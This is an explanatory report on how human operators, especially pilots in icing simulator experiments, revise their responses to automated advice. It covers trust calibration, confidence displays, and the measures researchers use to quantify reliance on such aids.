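# How operators revise their first response to automated advice: trust calibration and reversal under time pressure

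## What it means to revise a response to automated advice

An automated decision aid is a computer system that gives a person information or a recommendation and leaves the action to that person. Such aids warn air traffic controllers of aircraft on converging paths, mark suspicious areas on mammograms for radiologists, and report ice or nearby traffic to pilots. The advice is usually right, but when it is wrong, the person often finds out only after acting on it. Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, has a large literature on how far people follow such advice. A narrower part of that literature covers how people revise a first response, which means changing a choice they have already made or an action they have already taken, and whether the change leaves them better off.

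### From advice to outcome

Ice on an aircraft is a good example because the right response depends on where the ice is. Ice on the wing can make it stall, or lose lift, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose and adding power. Ice can also stall the tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back that keeps the nose from dropping. The pilot then recovers in the opposite way, by raising the nose, raising the flaps and reducing power, as AVweb's *Ice and Tail Stalls* explains. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey in which 93% of 386 regional airline pilots named visual checks as their main means of detecting ice. But pilots cannot always see the tail, especially at night.

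*Icing Encounter Flight Simulator* (Deters, Dimock and Selig, 2006) describes a fictional landing approach to show what an ice-detecting aid could do. A forty-seat turboprop is descending towards a mountain airport when the controller changes the runway. Ice starts to build up while the crew are busy with the new approach. At this point the aid would announce "tail icing likely".

In their story the announcement is correct. Suppose instead that the ice is on the wing. The pilot feels the airframe shake, believes the announcement, pulls the nose up, raises the flaps and cuts the power. This is about the worst response to a stalling wing. Airspeed falls, the shaking gets stronger and the aircraft sinks. The pilot now has to judge whether the response was wrong or has not had time to work. If it was wrong, the pilot has to push the nose down and add power while there is still enough height to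 recover.

In the cockpit example, the announcement is the advice, pulling up is the first response, and the falling airspeed and shaking are feedback. Pushing the nose down would be a revision, and what happens to the aircraft is the outcome. Revision and outcome need separate records because a pilot can make the right correction too late, or make none and survive by flying out of the cloud. The first response in this example is a reaction to the advice, but in many laboratory studies it is the answer a participant gives before seeing any advice.

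### Override, switch and reversal

A pilot can change course or decline to follow an automated aid at several moments, and studies often group these events under one heading.

In an override, the operator rejects advice before acting on it. For example, a pilot hears "tail icing likely" but remembers that very few aircraft are prone to tailplane stalls, a point that Flying's *Ice-Contaminated Tailplane Can Bring About Deadly Consequences* stresses, and treats the problem as a wing stall from the start. In a switch, the pilot has already concluded that the wing is stalling, but hears the announcement and decides before touching the controls that the tail is stalling instead. In a reversal, the pilot pulls the nose up on the aid's advice and then pushes it down again.

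None of these is good or bad in itself. Overrides had mixed results in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), where an aid called Caskade recommended that participants manoeuvre left or right. Participants followed 75.3% of the correct recommendations and 56.6% of the wrong ones. They overrode the aid more often when it was wrong, which suggests that they sometimes spotted the error, but they also rejected about a quarter of its correct recommendations. An earlier experiment in the same study found a difference in the same direction that was not statistically significant. A reversal can also be a mistake, if the pilot abandons a correct recovery just before it takes effect.

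A reversal comes later than a switch and draws on different evidence. The only new information for someone who switches is the aid's recommendation, while someone who reverses has seen the result of an action. That result is often better evidence, though it may be ambiguous and it arrives late. The action has also changed the situation. Lowering the nose again does not restore the altitude or airspeed that the aircraft has lost, so a pilot who reverses starts from a worse position than one who overrode the advice at the outset.

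The most common kind of experiment can capture only some of these events. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed AI advice when they should. Twenty used a procedure with two or more steps, in which the participant answers, sees the advice, and may then answer again. This procedure records switches directly, and it also records overrides, at least when the advice contradicts the first answer and the participant keeps that answer. Four studies, some of which used both procedures, showed the advice from the beginning. That design can reveal an override but not a switch, because nobody knows what the participant would have answered alone.

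Neither design can produce a reversal, because the photograph or loan application does not change between the first answer and the last, and the final answer ends the episode. To observe a reversal, an experimenter needs a task that continues over time and responds to what the participant does, such as a flight simulator or a simulated chemical plant. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, used such a task in their experiment on icing, which is the source of the term as used here. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review also relied on lay people or online crowd workers. Most of this recent evidence therefore concerns novices changing their minds about a static problem, and applying it to a pilot undoing a control input is a guess, though sometimes a reasonable one.

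### Trust and reliance

In their widely cited review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) argue that trust influences whether people follow or abandon an aid but does not fully determine it. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an aid will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, so an observer can measure it by counting how often a controller acts on an aid's warnings. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, which *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) recommends for measuring an attitude.

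In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the aid shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use it, and the intention leads to action if circumstances permit. Factors such as workload, confidence in one's own skill and the effort of using the aid can intervene along the way. An operator who trusts an aid and intends to use it may have no time to engage it, so reliance drops while trust stays the same. Conversely, a pilot who has lost trust in the ice detector may keep following it when flying at night with the tail out of sight, because nothing better is available. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls such cases "reliance without trust".

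Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that shows how much people's behaviour can differ from their opinions. Forty students performed a simplified flying task with an aid that told them when to press which button. They knew that the aid could err and that their gauges and map were always accurate. The aid's directives were correct 94% of the time, and the students' average guess was about 82%. Yet when the instruments contradicted the aid, which happened six times, the students followed the aid 3.92 times on average. Nearly a quarter followed it all six times, and only one student never did.

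A low opinion of the aid did not make these students check it. However, an accuracy estimate is a belief about the aid and only part of what Lee and See mean by trust. An accuracy of 82% is also still good enough to follow most of the time, particularly for students who had to keep a joystick on a moving target throughout and could spare little attention for the gauges. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) cite a similar argument in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, that operators may knowingly choose to depend on an unreliable aid to save effort for other work. In their own research on breast screening, a computer's prompts influenced readers' decisions even where the readers said they mistrusted it.

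### Calibration, and the errors on either side of it

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in an automated aid matches the aid's actual reliability, the share of cases in which its advice is correct. Designers want trust that fits the aid, because more trust is not always better, and neither is less. A pilot who expects an aid to be right nine times in ten has well-calibrated trust overall if the aid is right that often.

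That pilot may still not know which of the ten announcements to doubt. Lee and See therefore add further properties of trust. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with the aid's capability. With poor resolution, a large drop in capability barely changes trust. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in the aid's ability from moment to moment. Functional specificity is how much trust differs between the aid's functions according to its ability at each, so that a pilot might trust the detector on wing ice and doubt it on tail ice. For someone deciding whether to keep pulling the nose up, the aid's average accuracy matters less than whether this announcement is right. Some aids display system confidence, an estimate in each case of how likely the current advice is to be correct.

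Calibration has limits as an ideal. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) point out that it presupposes a way to establish whether the aid was correct and a fixed idea of what the decision is about. The question of where ice is located meets both requirements. Whether to continue the approach is less clear-cut, and an accurate ice report may not settle it.

Poorly calibrated trust can lead to mistakes in both directions, and so can haste or overload. Several terms for the mistakes overlap:

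| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Following advice that is wrong | The pilot treats a wing stall as a tail stall because the aid reported tail ice |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting advice that is right | The pilot dismisses a correct report of tail ice and extends full flaps |
| Automation bias | Using an automated cue in place of one's own search for and weighing of information | The pilot acts on the announcement without looking at the airspeed |
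| Commission error | Taking a wrong action because an aid recommended it | A student presses the button that the aid names while the gauge reads normal |
| Omission error | Missing a problem because the aid did not flag it | Ice builds up unnoticed because the detector stays silent |

Over-reliance here means only that a person followed wrong advice, whereas automation bias is a way of working. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) quotes the standard definition of automation bias, by Mosier and colleagues, as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A pilot who never looks at the instruments shows automation bias even when the aid is right. A pilot who checks everything, finds the evidence truly ambiguous and follows wrong advice shows over-reliance without automation bias. Alberdi and colleagues object to the word "over-reliance"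 partly because readers take it as an accusation of complacency, when the cause may be time pressure or too many false alarms. The objection is fair, and this report does not use the word to imply complacency.

Omission errors matter less for reversal because there is no action to undo, but they are common. Skitka's students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while a comparison group without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. Across all 100 events, the students with the aid still did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84.

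Some researchers reserve "compliance" for acting on a warning and "reliance" for doing nothing when no warning comes. This report uses "reliance" for both.

### When thinking takes time that the situation does not give

All these definitions apply even without time pressure, as when a doctor has a week to consider a scan. A task becomes time-critical when the situation changes while the person thinks, so that delay is a choice with its own risks. Benk and Sokol describe a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail with a thunderstorm coming. The hiker can go left, go right, or wait for the fog to clear. Waiting would give the hiker better information, but the storm would get closer.

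A deadline limits the time to think, but it does not by itself change the problem being judged. If an experimenter gives participants ten seconds to judge a photograph, the photograph stays the same throughout. In an aircraft, those ten seconds also use up altitude and may remove options.

The harm from delay can change sharply within one episode. Bragg and colleagues ran a computer simulation of a small turboprop in level cruise, in which five minutes of growing ice raised the wing's angle to the oncoming air by only 1.2 degrees. At that stage, a crew can take time to cross-check the aid. In the approach scenario that Deters and colleagues wrote, the trouble also builds for minutes, but then the crew lower full flaps and lose control shortly afterwards, close to the ground.

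Designers face the same trade-off when they choose what an aid should show. A status display shows what is happening, such as ice on the tail, and leaves the pilot to work out the response. A command display saves that step by giving the response itself, such as an instruction to raise the nose. Bragg and colleagues suggest that commands may be preferable in an emergency such as a stall, where the pilot must respond at once, even though some of those responses will be wrong. When there is more time, or when a wrong action would have very serious consequences, they lean towards status displays. An aid that gets people to act sooner also leads them to act more often before they have checked the advice. If the advice is wrong, any checking then happens while the mistaken action is already under way.

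## Flight-simulator experiments on icing advice

Pilots who encounter icing on a landing approach can reverse their first response, because a wrong action visibly worsens the situation while there may still be time to correct it. Nadine Sarter, a human factors researcher, ran two simulator experiments on such encounters with different colleagues. The first compared status and command displays, and the second tested whether pilots do better when the aid displays a confidence level for its advice.

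### Two stalls with opposite recoveries

The wing's lift acts behind the aircraft's centre of gravity and tips the nose down, so the tailplane usually has to push down to keep the aircraft level. *AC 91-74B* (2015), an icing guide from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains that lowering the flaps or speeding up moves the wing away from a stall but can steepen the angle at which air meets the tail. An iced tail may then stall and lose its downward push, and the nose drops. This is why the recovery from a tail stall is the opposite of the recovery from a wing stall.

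Pilots have poor evidence about whether the wing or the tailplane is in trouble. The tailplane is thinner than the wing and collects ice more efficiently, so the view of the wing is not a reliable guide to ice on the tail. *Ice advice*, from the US pilots' association AOPA, describes a Piper Malibu that pitched down when its pilot extended the flaps, with very little ice on the wings but half an inch on the tail. The pilot retracted the flaps and regained control, though this reversed the pilot's own action and not one taken on advice. An autopilot can also hide the pitching that comes before a tailplane stall. According to the FAA guide, even a working stall warning may come too late, because an iced wing stalls at a lower angle of attack than a clean one.

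Flap position is a more useful cue. According to *Flying*, a tailplane stall requires full or nearly full flaps, so a pilot whose flaps are up can rule it out. On a landing approach, however, the flaps are usually down and the aircraft is close to the ground.

Tailplane stalls are also rare, and regulators now treat the belief that they are common as a hazard. The FAA's *Small Airplanes* guidance bars tailplane stall recovery from training for aircraft types certificated after 1994 and for some other listed models. Roger Cox, a former accident investigator writing for Informa Markets, traces this policy to the 2009 crash of a Colgan Air turboprop. Investigators interviewed a range of the airline's pilots, and all of them vividly remembered a NASA training video on tailplane stalls, although their aircraft was immune to them. The investigators concluded that the crew had not tried a tailplane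 recovery on a stalled wing, but they still judged the video to be bad training for most pilots. By 2016 the FAA had found that nearly all the larger aircraft it evaluated, and most of the smaller ones, were not susceptible to tailplane stalls.

Sarter's experiments predate that change. In the first, pilots met tail ice as often as wing ice, so a pilot who always assumed wing ice would have been wrong in half of the icing encounters. In most aircraft flying today, the same assumption would almost always be right, and a pilot would have good reason to doubt an announcement of tail ice. The results help explain how people choose between two opposite actions at roughly even odds, but they are a poor guide to how often an ice detector would mislead an airline crew.

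### The Smart Icing System

The aid in these experiments came from the Smart Icing System, a project that engineers at the University of Illinois ran with NASA from 1998 to 2003. The team wanted to measure how ice was affecting the aircraft, rather than just detect the ice as conventional sensors do, because the same thickness of ice can have very different effects depending on its shape and position.

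Bragg and colleagues describe the idea as turning the whole aircraft into an ice sensor. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, receives measurements such as airspeed, control positions and the forces on the hinges of the control surfaces. From these it estimates how badly ice has degraded how the aircraft flies. The full system would use that estimate to run the de-icing equipment, inform the crew and keep the aircraft within safe limits. In severe icing it would also adjust the flight controls.

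In 230 simulated flights, the network's error exceeded 1% of the difference between a clean and a typically iced aircraft at only 0.31% of the moments sampled. All the flights were steady and level, with ice on both the wing and the tail. The network estimated the severity of the icing; distinguishing a tailplane problem from other effects of ice was still a goal for later work. Its precision also depended mainly on an accurate model of the hinge forces, which the team warned might not be available in practice.

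The experimenters set the advice in the first experiment to be right 70% of the time, so that figure doesn't measure the real system's accuracy. Nobody has measured that accuracy in airline service. According to *Smart Ice Management System*, the University of Illinois' short history of the project, no commercial aircraft ever carried the software, because installation was expensive and no regulation required it.

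### Pilots with right, wrong and no advice

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. The baseline group got no advice, the status group saw where the ice was, and the command group saw instructions for responding to it. Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches in a motion simulator that also reproduced the shaking of the airframe or controls. Eight approaches had wing ice, eight had tail ice and four had none. The experimenters also varied when the ice appeared, whether the autopilot was on and how familiar the icing condition was.

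Accurate information improved pilots' handling of the ice with either display. Inaccurate information made them do worse than pilots who had no aid. Bragg and colleagues plot the stall rates:

| Advice | Approaches ending in a stall |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 30.00% |
| Accurate | 18.08% |
| Inaccurate | 88.89% |

The plot does not label which pilots the accurate and inaccurate bars cover. It probably pools the status and command groups, because Bragg and colleagues offer it as an example of a pattern they report for both displays. The arithmetic is compatible with pooling but does not confirm it. If six of each pilot's 20 approaches came with wrong advice, the 18 advised pilots flew 108 such approaches, and 96 stalls in 108 is 88.89%. However, one display group alone would have flown 54 such approaches, and 48 stalls in 54 gives the same percentage.

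It is also unclear which approaches the percentages cover. Nine baseline pilots flew 144 approaches with ice, and 30% of 144 is not a whole number of stalls. The figure would fit 54 stalls across all 180 of their approaches, including those without ice. The 18.08% fits none of the obvious totals, so the researchers may have dropped some approaches or averaged differently. The percentages give a rough picture of the first experiment but are too uncertain to quote as the stall rate for command displays.

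Even a rough picture allows a useful calculation. If the three percentages cover comparable approaches, the overall stall rate for pilots with an aid that is right 70% of the time is

0.7 × 18.08% + 0.3 × 88.89% ≈ 39%.

This is higher than the 30% for pilots with no aid. The aid helped on most approaches but did harm overall, because a wrong message hurt about five times as much as a right one helped. At that ratio, the aid would have needed to be right about 83% of the time to break even. The threshold could be higher, since pilots would probably trust a more reliable aid more and find its rare errors harder to resist.

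Unaided pilots in the baseline group had only the instruments, the feel of the aircraft and their training, and they avoided a stall in 70% of approaches. Pilots given wrong advice had all of these too, but avoided a stall in only about 11%. The wrong advice seems to have led them to disregard evidence that would otherwise have been good enough, or to use it too late. Stall counts cannot distinguish these two possibilities, because pilots stall whether they never reverse their response or reverse it too late.

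### Why wrong commands cost more

Sarter and Schroeder found that inaccurate information was more harmful when it came as a command. It was also more harmful when the icing condition was unfamiliar, which is when a pilot has the least knowledge to check the advice against.

A plausible explanation is that a command display removes the step between diagnosis and action. A pilot who reads "tail ice" still has to work out what to do, and in doing so may remember that the flaps are up or notice that the shaking is in the wrong place. Because a status message describes the aircraft, the pilot can also check it against other evidence. An instruction to raise the nose gives the pilot less to check. The pilot can follow it without forming a view of where the ice is, and then has no diagnosis to reconsider when the airspeed falls.

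A simpler explanation is that commands get pilots to act before they have checked, so a wrong action has longer to do damage. The experiment was not designed to distinguish this explanation from the missing diagnosis. Adding the reason to the command ("tail ice: raise the nose") should help if the missing diagnosis is the problem, but it may not help much if pilots are acting too soon.

Researchers have drawn two somewhat different recommendations from the same results. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume the aid is perfectly reliable. A year later, Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, instead made an exception for emergencies such as a stall.

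A little algebra shows where the disagreement lies. Call the aid's reliability r. A display's overall stall rate is then

r × (stall rate when the advice is right) + (1 − r) × (stall rate when it is wrong).

Wrong commands may cause more stalls than wrong status messages, which would fit the larger performance cost that Sarter and Schroeder reported. If so, and if the two displays do equally well when they are right, the status display is better at any reliability below 100%, which is close to the 2001 conclusion. The exception for emergencies makes sense only if a correct command prevents stalls that a correct status message would not, because the pilot has no time to work out the response. That is quite possible when the aircraft is already stalling. But neither account gives separate stall rates for the two displays, and with nine pilots in each group the estimates would be imprecise anyway.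 The case for commands in emergencies therefore rests more on reasoning about time than on a result from this experiment.

### Showing pilots how confident the aid is

With either display, pilots who know the aid's average reliability are still unsure which messages to doubt. The Illinois team had already sketched a cockpit panel with a continuously updated reliability reading, and the second experiment tested this kind of information.

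McGuirl and Sarter had each of 30 instructor pilots, split into two groups of 15, fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator. They told the "fixed" group only how reliable the aid was overall. The "updated" group also saw the system's confidence in its advice as it changed. Price's (2012) dissertation on confidence displays, *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, adds that the overall reliability was again 70% and that the updated group could see the confidence level for the current approach and the four before it.

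The updated group had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, and they were more likely to reverse their initial response to the ice when that response was not working. Their estimates of the aid's accuracy were also closer to the truth. The published abstracts give no figures for these differences, so they don't show how large the effect on reversals was. Price reports that the fixed group made about twice as many errors on the main task and were more likely to follow the aid when they should not have, especially when they were busy. "Errors" may cover more than stalls, so this does not mean that the display halved the stall rate.

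The fixed group estimated the aid's accuracy less well than the updated group did, even though the experimenters had told them the figure at the start. Perhaps these pilots gave more weight to a few memorable failures than to that number, while the updated group had a running record to correct their impressions. The estimates concern only the aid's average accuracy, whereas the display was meant to help pilots with individual messages. The evidence that it helped is that fewer pilots in the updated group followed wrong advice.

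McGuirl and Sarter also checked whether the extra display took up too much attention. During each session one piece of equipment failed, and the pilots were supposed to notice the failure on a panel. Every pilot in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a good sign because the updated group did no worse. Price correctly objects that a test everyone fails cannot show whether one group had less attention to spare than the other. The result does show that both groups had little attention left over, which left them little capacity for checking advice.

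### Better first choices or more reversals

The experimenters controlled who saw the confidence display, so the difference in stalls between the groups is good evidence about the display's effect. The experiment does not establish that the updated group stalled less because they reversed more, since the pilots themselves chose whether to reverse. A skilled pilot may be both quicker to reverse and better at avoiding stalls for other reasons.

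The display could have reduced stalls in two ways. It could have led pilots to choose the right response at the start more often, or it could have led them to abandon wrong responses more often. An invented example shows how hard these are to tell apart from the stall rate alone. Suppose that pilots stall in 10% of approaches when their first response is right, in 90% when it is wrong and they stick to it, and in 40% when it is wrong and they reverse it. For every 100 approaches:

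| | No confidence display | Better first choices only | More reversals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong first responses | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Wrong responses that the pilot reversed | 6 | 3 | 27 |
| Expected stalls | 31 | 20.5 | 20.5 |

The last two columns have the same number of stalls, even though pilots in one of them reverse a wrong response no more readily than before. The example also shows why a good first choice helps more than a good correction. Halving the number of wrong first responses prevents as many stalls as raising the share of reversals from 20% to 90%, because a pilot who reverses has already lost height and speed. Different assumptions would change the exact numbers, but a good first choice would still help more as long as reversing is worse than being right at first.

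First choices probably did improve. According to Price, the updated group followed wrong advice less often, and much of that improvement must have happened before they touched the controls. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, describe a common strategy among the pilots of disagreeing with any advice that came with low confidence, which means overriding the aid at the outset.

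The additional reversals probably prevented some stalls too, since the updated group were more likely to reverse a failing response, and doing so should help if enough height remains. But the reversal rates are hard to compare because the two groups were reversing out of different situations. If the display helped pilots avoid some wrong first responses, the wrong responses that remained in the updated group were a different mix from those in the other group. Some would have come from following confident but wrong advice, which a pilot might be slow to abandon, and others from rejecting correct advice.

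A reversal in this experiment can also be a return to correct advice that the pilot first rejected. For example, the aid may correctly report tail ice with low confidence, and the pilot may reject the report, treat the problem as a wing stall and push the nose down. If the aircraft gets worse and the pilot then pulls up, this would count as a reversal under McGuirl and Sarter's measure, which concerns the initial response to the icing condition. Some of the extra reversals in the updated group may be of this type, but the abstracts do not separate them. The finding therefore supports the claim that confidence information makes pilots more willing to change a failing response, but it is weaker support for the narrower claim that pilots become more willing to abandon bad advice once they have acted on it.

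An experimenter could settle the matter by hiding the confidence display until the pilot has made a first response, then showing it to a randomly chosen half of the pilots. First choices would be the same on average in both halves, so any difference in stalls would come from what the pilots did afterwards. The experimenter could also hand over the aircraft with the wrong recovery already under way, though pilots may find it easier to undo someone else's mistake than their own.

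It is also unclear when the confidence reading changed. The abstracts call the information "continually updated", and Tatasciore and colleagues describe a graph that showed pilots whether confidence was high, low or variable. If the reading could fall during an approach, the drop may have prompted some reversals. If each approach had a single level, as Price's description suggests, the pilots who reversed had learned nothing new from the aid since their first response. They would have been reacting to the aircraft, perhaps with a more open mind because they had known from the start that the advice was doubtful. A designer who wanted to encourage reversals would need to know which happened.

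### The cost of rejecting all low-confidence advice

Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the pilots' habit of rejecting low-confidence advice was a problem whenever that advice was right. They do not say how often this happened, but we can work out when the habit does more good than harm.

Suppose that there is definitely ice on either the wing or the tail, and that the pilot has no evidence except the advice. Rejecting the advice then means doing the opposite. If both mistakes are equally serious, this is better only when the advice is wrong more than half the time. If low-confidence messages are right in three cases out of ten, a pilot who rejects them all will be right in seven. If they are right in six, the same pilot will be right in only four. An aid that is right 70% of the time overall could easily be right more than half the time when its confidence is low. A pilot who sees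 that confidence is lower than usual therefore knows that the advice is less reliable than usual, but not that the opposite action would be better.

The calculation assumes that the confidence reading is accurate. McGuirl and Sarter built this assumption into the experiment by defining system confidence as "an accurate system-generated prediction of its own accuracy" (quoted in Price). Real aids can give inaccurate confidence readings, and then even a pilot who applies the 50% rule correctly will make mistakes.

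Pilots usually have other evidence, and a low confidence reading is most useful as a prompt to look at it. They could check the flap setting, the airspeed and where the shaking is coming from before deciding. Rejecting the advice automatically skips that check. This is a form of automation bias cued by the confidence reading, even though it looks like healthy scepticism. Later experiments with students suggest that a similar habit occurs when confidence is high. Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, found that people reported more nonexistent targets as the aid's stated confidence rose.

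For a pilot on approach, the automatic rule is faster than checking, which takes seconds, and the updated group had no more time than anyone else. If these pilots rejected a correct message, they could still go back to the advice if they noticed in time that the aircraft's condition was getting worse. Their greater readiness to reverse may therefore have undone some of the harm their rule caused.

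## Measuring revision and calibration

Reversing actions more readily helps a pilot only if most of those actions were wrong, and a count of reversals does not show whether they were. Counts of switches and of followed advice have the same weakness. Researchers have devised many measures to address it, and two measures with the same name can give very different figures for the same person.

An invented example can illustrate all of these measures. An operator in a simulated chemical plant handles 100 faults, and in each one of two valves has stuck. The operator names a valve, sees which valve the aid names, and gives a final answer before touching anything. The aid is right about 80 of the faults.

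| | Aid right (80 trials) | Aid wrong (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator starts right | 50: keeps all 50 | 10: keeps 6, switches on 4 |
| Operator starts wrong | 30: switches on 21, keeps 9 | 10: keeps all 10 |

We assume that the operator never drops an answer that the aid confirms. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption in its model of advice-taking.

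The operator is right on 60 trials before seeing the advice and on 50 + 21 + 6 = 77 afterwards. The advice helps, but the operator would have scored 80 by always following it. The difference of three comes from the 15 trials on which the operator rejected the advice, correctly on 6 and wrongly on 9.

### Agreement and switching

The agreement rate covers every trial:

agreement rate = final answers that match the advice / all final answers = 85/100 = 85%.

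This looks like heavy reliance on the aid, but on 60 of those 85 trials the operator had already given the same answer. The switch fraction leaves those trials out:

switch fraction = switches to the aid's answer / trials on which the first answer differed from the advice = 25/40 = 62.5%.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the human's. Reliance in this sense is undefined when the two answers agree, because following the AI and following one's own judgment lead to the same choice.

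Neither figure reflects whether the advice was right. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, therefore separate how much people rely on an aid from how well they choose when to rely on it. If an aid is right on 80 of 100 two-choice trials and a person agrees with it on 85, the person's final score can range from 65, if all 15 rejections fall on right advice, to 95, if they all fall on wrong advice.

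Final accuracy alone is also misleading. If a new display persuaded the operator to copy the aid every time, accuracy would rise from 77% to 80%, even though the operator had stopped judging the advice.

The experimenter has to ask for a first answer to calculate a switch fraction, and asking changes the task. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real decisions nobody forms a separate judgement before the advice arrives, and that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, still argue for asking, because it distinguishes people the aid persuaded from people who already agreed with it. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, also asked for a first answer, which was a prediction about income, reoffending or dating.

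When a dataset doesn't include people's first answers, Berger and colleagues compare people who saw the advice with people who did not. Suppose 40% of unaided people disagree with the aid on a case, but only 15% of aided people do. The advice has reduced disagreement by 25 of a possible 40 percentage points, or 62.5%. This is only a group estimate, and changes in opposite directions cancel out in it.

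### Three versions of over-reliance

Researchers differ on which trials to count as over-reliance or under-reliance, and on what to divide by.

| What the researcher counts | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answers, out of all trials with wrong (or right) advice | 14/20 = 70% | 9/80 = 11% |
| Harmful switches (or missed corrections), out of the trials where one was possible | 4/10 = 40% | 9/30 = 30% |
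| The same events, out of all initial disagreements | 4/40 = 10% | 9/40 = 22.5% |

The 70% includes ten trials on which the operator had picked the wrong valve before the aid named it. Those trials still matter for plant safety, since the operator is about to work on the wrong valve either way. The 40% is a better measure of the aid's influence on the operator because it covers only the trials on which the operator had first picked the right valve. An experiment that shows the advice from the start can produce only the first row.

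The formulas in the third row come from the appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis. They are hard to interpret because the highest possible score depends on how often the aid is wrong. In this example, an operator who gave in to every piece of wrong advice would score only 10/40, or 25%, for over-reliance.

In the medical study *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) also count harmful switches, which they call "negative consultations", to measure automation bias. In each one, wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement. The example has four, or 4% of all trials. This count misses cases where automation bias does no harm because the aid is right.

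### Relative reliance on the aid and on oneself

Schemmer and colleagues propose a pair of measures that must be read together. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the trials on which the aid could correct the person, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers those on which it could mislead them:

RAIR = switches to right advice / trials with a wrong first answer and right advice = 21/30 = 70%

RSR = right answers kept / trials with a right first answer and wrong advice = 6/10 = 60%

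These are 100% minus the 30% and 40% in the middle row of the table. A perfect judge of advice would score 100% on both. Someone who copied the aid would score 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, and someone who ignored it would score 0% on RAIR and 100% on RSR.

Several researchers have tried to summarise the pair in a single figure. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports accuracy on the trials where the operator and the aid initially disagreed, which is 27/40 = 67.5% here. The operator would have scored 75% on the same trials by always following the aid.

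*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice, which gives 70/40 = 1.75. This ratio can be misleading, because an operator who followed only 7% of right advice and 4% of wrong advice would also score 1.75 while ignoring nearly all of the aid's advice.

RSR is also hard to estimate precisely when the aid is good, because people have few chances to resist wrong advice. The operator's 60% rests on ten trials, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%. With an aid that was right 98% of the time, at most two of 100 trials could count towards RSR.

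### Weight of advice

When the task calls for a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, for example, pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image. The usual measure is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

An expert who starts at 40%, sees advice of 60% and settles on 50% gives the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption. Negative values mean the person moved away from the advice, and values above 1 mean they overshot it.

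If the expert's first estimate and the advice are both 40%, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. The advice may still have had an effect, for instance by making the expert more certain, but this measure cannot capture it. Advice close to the first estimate can also produce extreme weights. With advice of 41% and a final estimate of 45%, the weight is 5, and a few such cases can dominate an average. Researchers often force extreme values into the range from 0 to 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can hide the true size of the effect.

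They also describe an alternative that never leaves that range:

size of the change / (size of the change + distance left between the final estimate and the advice).

However, this version doesn't distinguish movement toward the advice from movement away from it. With advice of 60%, an expert who moves from 40% to 45% scores 5/(5 + 15) = 0.25, and one who moves from 40% to 30% scores 10/(10 + 30), which is also 0.25. This version also only partly solves the original problem. When the advice equals the first estimate, any change scores 0.5, and the score for no change is still undefined.

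In the valve example, the average weight of advice equals the switch fraction. If one valve is coded as 0 and the other as 1, every switch has a weight of 1 and every answer kept against the advice has a weight of 0, so the average over the 40 disagreements is 0.625. The weight is undefined for the 60 trials with initial agreement. Weight of advice also has the switch fraction's main limitation, since a person can give a weight of 1 to terrible advice.

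### Sensitivity and bias

A person may follow a lot of wrong advice because they cannot tell it from right advice, or because they accept most advice of any kind. Signal detection theory separates the two. It starts from the hit rate H, the share of right advice that the person accepts, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of wrong advice that they accept. The function z converts each rate into a position on a normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

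d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, is 0 for someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often, and rises as they get better at telling the two apart. Bias, c, is negative for someone inclined to accept advice and positive for someone inclined to reject it.

Berger and colleagues count only the trials with an initial disagreement, so H equals RAIR and F equals 100% minus RSR. For the operator, H is 70% and F is 40%, which gives d′ = 0.78 and c = −0.14, a modest sensitivity with a slight leaning towards the aid. Across ten real datasets, they report that people adopted an average of 34% of right opposing advice and 20% of wrong opposing advice. These averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, a clear leaning towards people's own first answers.

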